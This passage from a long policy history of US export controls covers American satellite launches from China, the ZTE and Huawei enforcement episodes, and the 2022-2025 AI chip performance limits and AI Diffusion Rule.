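The government did not have to raise the limit as computers improved. A fixed limit covers more goods each year as ordinary machines pass it, and the same is true of the TPP thresholds BIS now uses for AI chips. The government accepted that result for Tier 4. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) gives the Tier 4 limit as 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386. In 2006 BIS converted the limit to the new unit, at 0.00001 weighted teraflops, and kept it at that level.

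## American satellites launched from China, 1988 to 2014

In the 1990s the US government approved satellite exports to China one project at a time, whereas it raised the computer limit for every exporter at once. The satellite arrangement was negotiated from the start, with China accepting quotas, minimum prices and security rules in exchange for the right to launch American-built satellites. Chinese rockets carried the satellites for nine years, until 1999. By then Congress had put satellite exports under a statute that the President could not change, and it did not relax that statute until 2013.

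### The bargain and its waivers

A company that sends a satellite to a foreign launch site is exporting it, even if the satellite's owner is in a third country. On 9 September 1988 the Reagan administration told Congress that it would license the first exports for launch from China: two satellites for Australia and one for AsiaSat, a Hong Kong consortium in which a Chinese state company held a stake. Another state company, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, sold the launches.

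China's Long March rockets used the same boosters as its intercontinental missiles, so the administration promised Congress an agreement to protect American technology from "possible misuse or diversion." *China*, a Congressional Research Service chronology (Kan 2003), dates that agreement to 17 December 1988. The two governments apparently had to renegotiate it, and they signed a replacement on 11 February 1993.

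The United States and China agreed to limit how much business China could take from Western launch companies. Under a six-year agreement of January 1989, China could launch nine American-built satellites by the end of 1994, at prices "on a par" with those of its Western competitors. A new agreement in March 1995 allowed 11 more launches to geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator, and set a price floor 15 per cent below Western prices. In May 1997 the US Trade Representative reported that China had broken the pricing rules on one launch.

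The bargain was only months old at the time of the Tiananmen Square killings. In February 1990 Congress responded by suspending exports of munitions to China and of satellites for launch there, but it allowed the President to lift the suspension by reporting that this was in the "national interest." George H. W. Bush had already used a similar power in December 1989. Kan counts 13 waivers by Bush and Bill Clinton, covering 20 satellite projects:

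| Year | President | Waivers | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Bush | 1 | 1 |
| 1991 | Bush | 1 | 2 |
| 1992 | Bush | 1 | 6 |
| 1993 | Clinton | 1 | 2 |
| 1994 | Clinton | 1 | 1 |
| 1996 | Clinton | 7 | 7 |
| 1998 | Clinton | 1 | 1 |

Kan lists China as the user in one of the first 12 projects and in five of the last eight. The waivers began as a way to give China launch business, but by 1996 they also allowed it to obtain American satellites.

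Washington also made the launch trade depend on China's missile exports, partly because the same Chinese organisations worked on rockets and missiles. In June 1991 the Bush administration imposed sanctions over missile technology that China had transferred to Pakistan, which stopped most satellite licences. It waived the sanctions in March 1992, after China agreed to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of voluntary guidelines on missile exports.

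The Clinton administration imposed similar sanctions in August 1993, again over Pakistan. This time the State Department argued that the sanctions covered all satellites, and the Commerce Department argued that they covered none. Hughes and Martin Marietta, two of the main satellite makers, lobbied the White House, and in January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites. In October 1994 China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles above a certain range and payload, and the sanctions ended on 1 November.

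### The move to the Commerce Department

The State and Commerce Departments both had a claim to license satellite exports. State licenses arms exports, which it lists on the US Munitions List and controls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Commerce licenses dual-use goods under looser rules. In October 1992 State transferred to Commerce the licensing of commercial communications satellites that had none of nine sensitive features. Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided in October 1995 to keep the rest under State's control, but President Clinton overruled him in March 1996. The two departments issued the regulations for the transfer in October and November 1996.

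Security at the launch site depended partly on which department issued the licence. The Defense Department sent monitors to launches licensed by State, but not to three launches of Hughes satellites in 1995 and 1996 that needed only a Commerce licence. After late 1996, Defense officials required monitors for Commerce licences as well.

### The failed launches of 1995 and 1996

On 26 January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded after lift-off and destroyed Apstar-2, one of those three Hughes satellites. Hughes investigated for about six months and met Chinese engineers several times. It concluded that severe winds had caused the rocket's fairing, the nose cone that encloses the satellite, to collapse. China Great Wall thought the winds had shaken the satellite apart. One licensing officer at Commerce cleared the Hughes report for release to China without consulting State or Defense.

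On 15 February 1996, another Long March rocket, carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite Loral had built, crashed into a village. Chinese officials reported six deaths and 57 injuries, and the true toll was probably higher. Chinese investigators traced the failure to a bad solder joint in the guidance system. The insurers wanted confirmation from outside China, so Loral formed a committee of satellite companies, including Hughes, to review the Chinese findings.

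The committee met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and then in Beijing, and interviewed more than 100 engineers and technicians with no American monitor present. It sent a draft report to the participants, including Chinese officials, on 7 May 1996. Three days later, Loral's head of export controls told the committee's chairman not to send it to China. Loral gave the report to the State and Defense Departments on 13 May and described all its contacts with the Chinese in a disclosure that June.

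Critics of Clinton's China policy later used the Loral affair to attack the transfer to Commerce. Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* points out that the affair came before the transfer. The Hughes case supports the critics better, because Commerce had licensed Apstar-2 in 1994 under the partial transfer of 1992.

### What the investigators found

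In two classified studies in 1997, Air Force intelligence and the Pentagon office that reviews technology exports reportedly concluded that Loral and Hughes had helped China improve its missiles and harmed national security. CIA analysts found no "proliferation concerns" at the time. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation that September.

In a December 1998 assessment of the Hughes case, Pentagon analysts concluded that Hughes had given Chinese engineers enough know-how to correct the oversimplified mathematical models they used to design rockets, including their calculations of the forces on the fairing. The analysts thought this know-how could help China improve its missiles but had probably not altered the military balance. They did not examine whether the Chinese army had used it.

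The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May 1999 that it had found no evidence of American technology in the missiles China had already deployed, and that help from other countries had probably mattered more. But it concluded that the launches had given China information it could use to improve its present and future missiles. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox went further and accused both companies of deliberately acting without the licences they needed.

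Some of this disagreement was about how closely a satellite launcher resembles a missile. The CIA compared 11 categories of technology and equipment and judged six to be the same in both and four to be similar, with only the warhead unique to missiles. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists replied that a Long March was longer than the missile it came from and carried a larger nose cone, so it faced different stresses. By his argument, Hughes's advice on fairings would have been of little use to a missile designer. That argument applies less well to Loral's review, because government reviewers in 1998 were most worried that Chinese engineers had seen how Western firms diagnose a failure, which would help them with any rocket.

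China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002, after years of failures. This is weak evidence that the advice had worked, as some believed, because Chinese engineers had found the faulty solder joint themselves and would presumably have fixed it anyway.

Both companies denied harming national security. Loral said in May 1998 that it had not told China how to repair its rockets, although it admitted that the committee had given China a report before consulting the State Department. Hughes said that Commerce had approved its report. The Justice Department closed its investigation in January 2002 without bringing charges.

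The State Department pursued the companies for civil violations instead. Loral settled for $20 million without admitting or denying the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in March 2003 and expressed regret for not obtaining licences. Lockheed Martin had paid $13 million in 2000 over a study of a Chinese rocket motor. These settlements show that the State Department thought it had a strong case on licensing, but not how much China's missile programme gained.

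### Congress takes control

The *New York Times* revealed the criminal investigation on 4 April 1998 and reported that Clinton had signed a waiver in February for Chinasat-8, another Loral satellite, over the Justice Department's objections. A White House memorandum that the newspaper printed in May confirmed that the department's criminal division had warned that a waiver "could have a significant adverse impact on any prosecution." Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, was the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the decision.

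The House voted by 364 to 54 on 20 May to ban satellite exports to China, and by 409 to 10 in June to set up the Cox committee. The Senate's bill had no such ban, and in September negotiators from the two chambers dropped the ban and agreed instead to return satellite licensing to the State Department, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1999. Clinton signed the act on 17 October, six and a half months after the first article, but said he "strongly opposed" the transfer. Congress had changed the law before the Cox committee, its main inquiry, approved its report in December.

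U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* moved all satellites and related items on the Commerce list to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999. Licences Commerce had already issued and applications it had already received stayed under the old rules. For launches outside the NATO countries and other major allies, the Defense Department had to monitor every stage at the exporter's expense. Any American company that joined an investigation of a failed foreign launch needed a State Department licence for that work, a requirement that directly addressed what Hughes and Loral had done.

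Congress let the President keep the power to waive the Tiananmen sanctions but made it harder to use. Each waiver for a launch from China now needed a detailed justification under 13 headings, including the satellite's militarily sensitive features and the number of American jobs at stake in each state. Congress also declared that the President should not issue a blanket waiver, which White House staff had proposed in March 1998 in return for Chinese cooperation on missiles.

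Approvals were already becoming scarce before the act took effect. On 23 February 1999 the administration refused to let Hughes export a satellite for a $450 million mobile telephone project, because it feared the Chinese army would use the satellite. Commerce had supported the sale, and State and Defense had opposed it. In February 2000 the State Department stopped processing satellite licences for China. It held Loral's application for Chinasat-8 until January 2001 and then returned it without a decision.

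China made four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none in the next three years. The last of these launches, in June 1999, carried two satellites for Iridium, a satellite telephone network. The President could still grant waivers after the launches stopped, but Kan, writing in October 2003, records none after the one for Chinasat-8.

### The promise of November 2000

The Clinton administration tried to revive the trade with a second bargain. On 21 November 2000 China said it did not intend to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and promised to publish a list of missile-related goods whose export it would control. In return the United States waived sanctions on Chinese organisations for past missile sales to Pakistan and Iran. It also agreed to resume processing satellite licences, without promising to approve any, and to discuss extending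 the launch trade agreement, due to expire at the end of 2001.

American officials soon doubted that China was keeping its commitments. Secretary of State Colin Powell spoke of "outstanding issues" on a visit to Beijing in July 2001, and experts from the two governments met there on 23 August without settling them. On 1 September the State Department imposed two-year sanctions on a Chinese company for sending missile technology to Pakistan. By law, the sanctions also covered all Chinese government activity in missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft, which blocked satellite licences for the whole state space industry.

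The second bargain had lasted just over nine months and produced no commercial launches from China. The launch trade agreement then expired on schedule. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2003) notes that in August 2002 China published the missile export controls it had promised 21 months earlier. But President George W. Bush did not lift the sanctions. In September 2003 the State Department imposed new sanctions on another Chinese company, and these blocked satellite exports for two more years.

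Companies also served Chinese customers without using Chinese rockets. AsiaSat's fourth satellite, built by Hughes and later Boeing, was launched from Cape Canaveral in April 2003. APT Satellite, a Hong Kong company partly owned by a Chinese state firm, had planned to use a Chinese rocket to launch a satellite it had ordered from Loral. Loral bought half of the satellite in September 2002, and the two companies arranged for a Californian firm to launch it.

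### What the statute cost satellite makers

The 1999 rules applied to satellite sales everywhere, not only to China, and the industry soon blamed them for lost business. The Satellite Industry Association argued in February 2001 that California's satellite makers had lost $1.2 billion in potential revenue to European rivals since the transfer. It calculated that the American share of orders for geostationary commercial satellites, measured against Europe's, had fallen from 76 per cent (19 orders) in 1997 to 45 per cent (13 orders) in 2000.

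Those figures imply that American and European makers together won about 25 orders in 1997 and 29 in 2000, so a shrinking market does not explain the American decline. But the association wanted licensing returned to the Commerce Department, and it started its comparison in a peak year, two years before the transfer. With so few orders, a single sale also changed the American share by three or four percentage points.

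Later losses are even harder to attribute to the law. Commercial launches worldwide fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001, and Boeing complained of industry-wide overcapacity. GAO found in June 2001 that State and Commerce took about the same time to review licences, which weakens the claim that slow licensing at State drove customers away.

The Departments of Defense and State made a stronger case for harm in their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), which Congress had requested. Under ITAR, a foreign company needed American permission to resell any satellite that contained a part from the Munitions List, however minor. Under Commerce's rules, it could usually resell a satellite without a licence if controlled American parts made up less than 25 per cent of its value. The two departments concluded that foreign manufacturers hesitated to buy from suppliers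 who could not guarantee permission to resell. Other countries were pursuing "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no American parts.

According to the departments' own figures, the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences in 2011 for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions, and only 0.3 per cent were refused or sent back for lack of information. This high approval rate is compatible with many lost sales, because a buyer who has switched to a European supplier never appears in the licensing records. The departments explained how the rules drove buyers away but did not estimate how many had left. It is reasonable to conclude that the statute hurt American parts makers, but nobody has shown by how much.

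They also doubted that the statute had improved security much. Other countries were selling comparable satellites under lighter controls, and American officials learned less about foreign space programmes when those programmes stopped buying American parts.

### The loosening of 2013 and 2014

The statute stayed in force for years despite these complaints because no president could act on them alone. According to the White House's *Release of National Security Report on Revising U.S. Export Controls on Satellites*, satellites were the only goods on the Munitions List whose controls the President could not legally adjust. Representative Sam Gejdenson introduced a bill to return licensing to Commerce in May 2000. Representatives Howard Berman and Dana Rohrabacher tried again in 2001, with a proposal that would still have left launches from China under the State Department. They won over the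 House International Relations Committee, but the Armed Services Committee struck out the proposal and the House never voted on it.

The 2012 assessment gave Congress a reason to change the law. The Senate passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2013 by 81 votes to 14 and the House by 315 to 107, PolitiFact reported. President Barack Obama signed it on 2 January 2013. The act repealed the requirement to keep satellites on the Munitions List and let the President decide which ones to move off it.

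BIS and the State Department published the new rules on 13 May 2014. Radiation-hardened circuits moved to Commerce's control on 27 June and most commercial satellites on 10 November. The satellites had by then been on the Munitions List for 15 years and eight months under the 1998 law. Clinton's earlier transfer of satellites to Commerce, made on his own authority, had lasted two years and four months.

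For China, Congress replaced one restriction with another. The 2012 assessment had warned that the Tiananmen sanctions, which banned exports of munitions to China and launches of American satellites there, would not stop China from buying a satellite already in orbit or parts that were no longer classed as munitions. The two departments therefore recommended a presumption of denial for China. Congress went further in the 2013 act, which barred satellites and parts that moved to Commerce's list from going to China, directly or indirectly, or flying on a Chinese government rocket. The President could waive the ban case by case in the national interest if he notified Congress, according to Inside Defense's *Satellite Controls*.

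The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the bar strictly. One company asked it to let foreign satellites go to China without a licence if American parts made up no more than a quarter of their value, as Commerce's rules allowed for most countries. BIS replied in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) that the 2013 act did not permit this, and that it would have refused on security grounds even if it had. A European satellite with a single specially designed American connector still needed a licence from Washington before it could go to China.

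## ZTE and Huawei, 2017 to 2024

The satellite launches depended on promises by the Chinese government, but in 2017 and 2018 the United States settled directly with a Chinese company, ZTE, a Shenzhen maker of phones and telecommunications equipment that had broken US export law. Huawei, its larger rival, had no settlement. From 2019 BIS required a licence for exports to Huawei, and it later licensed some suppliers to keep selling to the company. ZTE's second settlement was still in force in December 2025, seven and a half years after ZTE signed it. The Huawei licences lasted about three and a half years, until BIS revoked those held by Intel, Qualcomm and others.

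### The 2017 settlement and the ban of April 2018

For several years ZTE sold routers, servers and microprocessors to Iran in breach of the US trade embargo, and also shipped equipment to North Korea. In early 2016, while under investigation, it set up a team of employees to destroy records of its recent Iranian business so that its own outside lawyers and accountants would not find them. Each member signed a secrecy agreement that carried a penalty of about $150,000.

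In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations and accepted $1.19 billion in penalties from three government departments, which the US Department of Commerce (2017) called the largest ever in an export control case. BIS's share was $661 million. BIS suspended $300 million of that for a seven-year probation, along with a seven-year denial order that would have barred ZTE from any transaction in goods covered by the US export regulations. BIS could collect the money and impose the ban if ZTE broke the terms, which included telling BIS the truth.

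ZTE's lawyers had told the government in two letters that the company had disciplined or would soon discipline 39 people over the scheme. In February 2018 BIS asked for details of those employees' jobs, pay and bonuses. In March ZTE admitted that the letters were false. It had sent the promised reprimands only after BIS asked, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses.

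ZTE argued that no rational company would have risked a ruinous ban to avoid reprimanding its staff, and asked for time to investigate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refused. In its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, an official reasoned that paying another $300 million was unlikely to make ZTE truthful when the $892 million it had already paid had not. On 15 April 2018, 33 days after giving notice, BIS imposed the full seven-year ban. The first settlement had lasted less than 13 months. ZTE relied on American chips, software and components, and soon had to halt its main operations.

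### Trump's intervention and the second settlement

President Trump was then negotiating with China over trade and wanted its help with North Korea. On 13 May he wrote on Twitter that he and Xi Jinping were working to give ZTE "a way to get back into business, fast." According to TRT World's *White House has deal to lift sanctions on China's ZTE*, he also spoke of easing the ban "as a favour" to Xi, although US officials described the penalties as a security matter separate from the trade talks.

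BIS and ZTE signed a new settlement in June. BIS lifted the ban in July, after about three months, once ZTE had paid $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow, an account that a bank holds until the parties meet certain conditions. The two settlements compare as follows:

| | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS penalty | $661 million | $1.761 billion, including $361 million already paid |
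| Part held back | $300 million, suspended | $400 million, in escrow |
| Suspended ban | Seven years | Ten years |
| Audit reports | Six | Nine |
| Monitor | Three years, under ZTE's guilty plea | Also a compliance coordinator chosen by BIS, for ten years |
| Management | Four officials dismissed under the guilty plea | Both boards and all senior leaders replaced |

The main addition was the coordinator. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Superseding Settlement Agreement* has the coordinator report equally to ZTE's leadership and to BIS, with a staff of at least six at ZTE's expense and access to all records and employees relevant to compliance. ZTE also agreed to let American officials check how it uses American goods in China, outside the understanding between the American and Chinese governments that normally covers such visits.

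If BIS finds a breach, it can take the $400 million in escrow, impose the ten-year ban and revoke any export licence in which ZTE has an interest. ZTE is entitled to notice and a chance to respond, but it gave up its rights to appeal and to go to court. If ZTE complies for the whole ten years, BIS must give up the escrowed money and the ban, and cannot bring new proceedings over the old violations. Other departments can still act against ZTE.

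The ZTE settlement was partly a concession in trade talks that soon failed. The United States began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods in July 2018, the same month that BIS lifted the ban, but left the settlement in place.

### Why the Senate could not restore the ban

Many members of Congress thought Trump had rescued a company that had lied to investigators and might help China spy. In June 2018 senators from both parties added a provision to the annual defence bill to restore the April penalties. Nextgov's *Senate moves to maintain ZTE sanctions* (2018) quotes its central rule, that the President's office "may not modify any civil penalty, including a denial order," once the government had found that a Chinese telecommunications company had violated export controls. The Senate adopted it despite late lobbying by Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, according to WHYY's *Senators move to reverse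 Trump's deal lifting sanctions on China's ZTE*.

The House bill would only have stopped the government from doing business with ZTE, and on 23 July negotiators from the two chambers announced that they had dropped the Senate's ban. The final bill barred federal agencies from dealing with ZTE and Huawei but left BIS's settlement in place, whereas the 1998 defence bill had taken satellite licensing away from the Commerce Department.

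Those involved gave different reasons for dropping the ZTE ban from the defense bill. A Republican aide told the Washington Examiner (*Republicans stripped ZTE penalties from defense bill, Chuck Schumer says*) that the White House had "pressured House Republicans" to leave it out. MeriTalk reported that Senator Marco Rubio, one of the ban's sponsors, thought negotiators had to "cave on #ZTE" to get a law they wanted more, one tightening the review of foreign investment. Congressional sources told Foreign Policy (*Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE*, 2018) that the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, had counted the provision as a loss of $1.3 billion from ZTE's fine. Congress would have had to find that money elsewhere.

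The budget argument is the weakest. ZTE had paid $1 billion in June, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), and had waived any right to ask for a refund. The budget estimate may have been made before the payment, but one congressional source told Foreign Policy that there were "definitely ways to find mandatory money" and that Democrats had used the estimate as cover. The White House's opposition explains more, because it put pressure on the chamber that had never passed the ban. FreightWaves reported that the administration also argued that the provision violated the separation of powers.

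### ZTE since 2018

Reuters' *China's ZTE may pay more than $1 billion to the US* (2025) reported that ZTE still had American suppliers, buying from Intel and AMD and using Qualcomm chips in its high-end phones. It also reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether ZTE had paid bribes for telecommunications contracts in South America and elsewhere, and that the Commerce Department was reviewing the same facts to see whether ZTE had broken the 2018 settlement.

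Two people familiar with the case said officials were working on a deal that would have ZTE pay more than $1 billion. Without a deal, BIS could restore the ban. ZTE did not comment on the report, but it had told staff and investors in 2024 that it had "zero tolerance" for corruption. ZTE's ten-year probation runs until June 2028.

Other agencies have tightened restrictions in the meantime. ZTE is on the Federal Communications Commission's list of companies whose equipment it considers a security risk, and in August 2026 the commission proposed fining ZTE and another Chinese company for not disclosing all their corporate identities (Dreid 2026, *FCC Wants To Fine Covered Chinese Cos. $188K*).

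### Huawei's temporary and individual licences

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, for every item covered by the export regulations. The Congressional Research Service describes the restrictions on Huawei as part of a wider American effort to keep its equipment out of 5G networks worldwide.

BIS eased the restrictions on Huawei with a temporary general licence, a published permission that any exporter could use until it expired. It let suppliers maintain networks and phones already in use, but not sell Huawei parts for new products. BIS renewed the licence for short periods, then let it lapse in August 2020, after about 15 months. Because each term was short, BIS could end the licence without revoking it.

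For other sales, suppliers had to apply for licences individually. Clarke reports in *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei* that BIS generally refused licences for 5G items and granted them for 4G items, which it considered less critical. Qualcomm could sell Huawei 4G phone chips, and Intel could sell it some laptop and server processors.

The best figures on Huawei licences come from data that BIS gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee, covering 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021. BIS received 169 applications involving Huawei and approved 113, according to Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*. The approved licences were worth $61 billion. PYMNTS gives an approval rate of 69 per cent, slightly above the 67 per cent these figures imply, perhaps because some applications were still undecided. Over the same period BIS approved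 more than 90 per cent of applications to supply SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, worth nearly $42 billion.

The published accounts do not give the value of the applications that BIS refused. The other 56 Huawei applications may not all have been refusals, because BIS can return an application without deciding it. The $61 billion also overstates the trade, because exporters do not have to use a licence in full. Foley Hoag's lawyers pointed out that companies presumably applied mostly for items they were confident posed no security risk.

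These approvals angered Republicans in Congress. In a March 2023 letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), its chairman, Michael McCaul, told BIS that Huawei could "still buy significant amounts of U.S. technology." He also claimed that the policy denied "few, if any" licences. BIS approved more than $23 billion of exports to all listed Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2022 and refused 8 per cent of applications. When the committee released those figures, it noted that the head of BIS could change the policy on his own authority.

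### The revocation of May 2024

BIS revoked some licences to export to Huawei on 7 May 2024. Alper, Potkin and Shepardson (2024) reported that companies were told that day that their licences had ended with immediate effect (*US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei*). The Commerce Department confirmed the revocations but did not name the licence holders. Qualcomm and Intel identified themselves in investor filings. Qualcomm had been licensed to sell Huawei "4G and other integrated circuit products, including Wi-Fi products," according to Fox Business' *US blocks some Intel, Qualcomm exports to China over Beijing's objections*.

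Licences usually last four years, so the earliest ones in the committee's data probably had only months left. BIS could have let them expire and refused new ones, as it had done with the temporary general licence, but it cut off sales at once.

The Entity List entry has outlasted all these licences, and the government still enforces it. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million to settle allegations that it had improperly exported technology to Huawei (Jarvis, *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*, 2026). On 24 November 2026 a New York jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 criminal counts, including bank fraud, sanctions violations and conspiring to steal trade secrets. The judge will sentence the company in September 2027, and Huawei expects to appeal (The Business Times, *Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*, 2026).

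### Why the ZTE settlement lasted and the Huawei licences did not

The most obvious difference is that ZTE had agreed to an enforceable penalty. If it broke the terms, it could lose $400 million and access to American supplies for ten years, so it had a strong reason to comply. BIS had also agreed to leave the ban suspended as long as ZTE complied. Huawei had promised nothing in return for the licences, which belonged to its suppliers. Neither Huawei nor Intel could protect the licences by complying, because BIS could revoke them without finding a breach. BIS has the same power over the licences it later granted for Nvidia's H200.

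A penalty was not enough by itself, however. The 2017 settlement included one, and ZTE broke its terms within four months by sending the second false letter. By June 2018 ZTE had been through a ban and had to accept a BIS appointee with access to its records, either of which could have made it more careful. It may still have broken the new agreement, since one of Reuters' sources said investigators had traced the most recent bribery-related act to 2018. If so, the settlement survived partly because BIS had not yet acted.

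Changes of administration do not explain either outcome. The ZTE settlement survived the change from Trump to Joe Biden in 2021 and back to Trump in 2025. BIS granted Huawei licences in Trump's last months and kept granting them under Biden, whose own officials revoked them more than three years later. Before the revocations, Congress had published the licensing figures and criticised BIS for them.

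Huawei's technical progress weakened the trade. In 2023 the company released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which reduced its need for Qualcomm's chips. Huawei still bought more than 40 million chipsets from Qualcomm that year, but shortly before the revocation Qualcomm told investors that it expected the business to end in 2024. Fierce Network's *Intel and Qualcomm hit by latest mobile Huawei export ban* suggested that Qualcomm might have known the revocation was coming. Qualcomm left its forecast for the quarter unchanged, while Intel issued a revenue warning.

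Huawei's progress is a weaker explanation for why BIS revoked the licenses. Alexis Serfaty, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media for *US revokes permission to sell chips to Huawei* that the licensed chips went into consumer phones and computers and were hardly a threat to national security. Officials may have wanted to slow a company that was catching up, but the Commerce Department did not say so when it confirmed the revocations.

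A company's technical progress also affects how well a penalty works. The 2018 ban nearly destroyed ZTE because it had no substitute for American parts, and in 2025 it still relied on Qualcomm for its best phones. A suspended ban would be a much weaker threat to Huawei, which has spent years replacing the American chips it can no longer buy.

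## The chip rules of 2022 and the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS had restricted ZTE and Huawei by name, but in October 2022 it set a performance limit on AI chips, as the United States had done for computers in the 1990s. The limit has stayed at the same figure for four years, through a change of president and a partial reopening of sales to China. The AI Diffusion Rule, a far more ambitious scheme that BIS published in January 2025, remained in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it.

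### The first limit and Nvidia's redesigned chips

BIS announced its controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, with a presumption of denial for China. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, argued that China was using such chips for autonomous military systems, nuclear and hypersonic weapons design, and mass surveillance.

The rule covered a chip only if its computing score, which BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP), was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data speed condition mattered because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

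Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second. The rules covered only chips that met both, so Nvidia sold China the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800 from the newer H100 in the same way. Chinese developers got slower connections between chips, but each chip kept its full computing power.

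### TPP and performance density

BIS revised the rule on 17 October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it replaced the connection speed test with one for performance density, saying it wanted to close loopholes and ensure that the controls "remain durable." It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through third countries. The changes took effect on 17 November 2023 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023), 13 months after the first rule.

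A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. AI chips can usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the score is the same for both formats.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), exporters count the area of all processor dies made with modern non-planar transistors, which stand up from the chip's surface, including any memory on those dies. They leave out small component dies made with older flat transistors, so a maker cannot lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to a chip.

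Under the revised rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. The density test stops makers from selling, without a licence, small, efficient chips that buyers could combine. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 on a die of 400 square millimetres has a density of 10 and needs a licence. On a die of 800 square milletres its density falls to 5, below the threshold, but the company uses twice as much advanced silicon for the same computing power.

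That larger chip would still fall into a "grey zone" below the main limits. The zone covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. An exporter could send these chips to China without a licence only after notifying BIS.

Three Nvidia chips show how the tests work. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 and H200 perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision, performs about 296 trillion. All three have a die area of about 814 square millimetres. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and its density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4.

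| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Result under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Needs a licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Needs a licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below the limits and the grey zone |

The H20's TPP was 32 points, or just over 1 per cent, below the grey zone, so Nvidia could sell it to China without even notifying BIS. Nvidia did so until April 2025, when the government told it to obtain a licence.

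The H200 has the same score as the H100, although its larger and faster memory lets it run large models more quickly. GAO had found the same flaw in the old MTOPS formula for computers.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

The 2023 limits determined which chips BIS controlled, but exporters could still send any number of them to most of the world. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office, to control the quantity as well. It required a licence for advanced AI chips to every country, and then sorted countries into three groups with very different terms. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes them:

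| Group | Countries | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and Britain | Unlimited, under a licence exception |
| Restricted | Those under a US arms embargo, including China, and Macau | Presumption of denial |
| All others | The rest of the world, including Poland, Israel and India | A default cap of 790 million TPP per country |

The cap was about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027. A government could as much as double its country's cap by making security commitments to Washington. Small orders were exempt from the cap. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit for these orders as 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s.

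Large data-centre operators could apply for approved status. A company based in the United States or a close ally could get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere, provided it kept at least 75 per cent of its advanced chips in those countries and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. An operator with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the default cap for all Malaysian buyers together. Other companies could get approval only for named countries, with a limit on computing power in each.

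With the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also controlled AI models for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. For most destinations, BIS would presume that it should deny an application, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

### The arguments over the rule

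BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* presented the controls as necessary for national security and the exceptions as a way to ease exports to safer destinations. The case for caps is that a licence requirement for China does little if a Chinese company can smuggle chips through a middleman in Malaysia or rent them there. A cap limits how many chips can be diverted through any one country, even if BIS fails to identify the middlemen. The caps also gave governments a reason to improve their security, because doing so could earn them a larger allocation.

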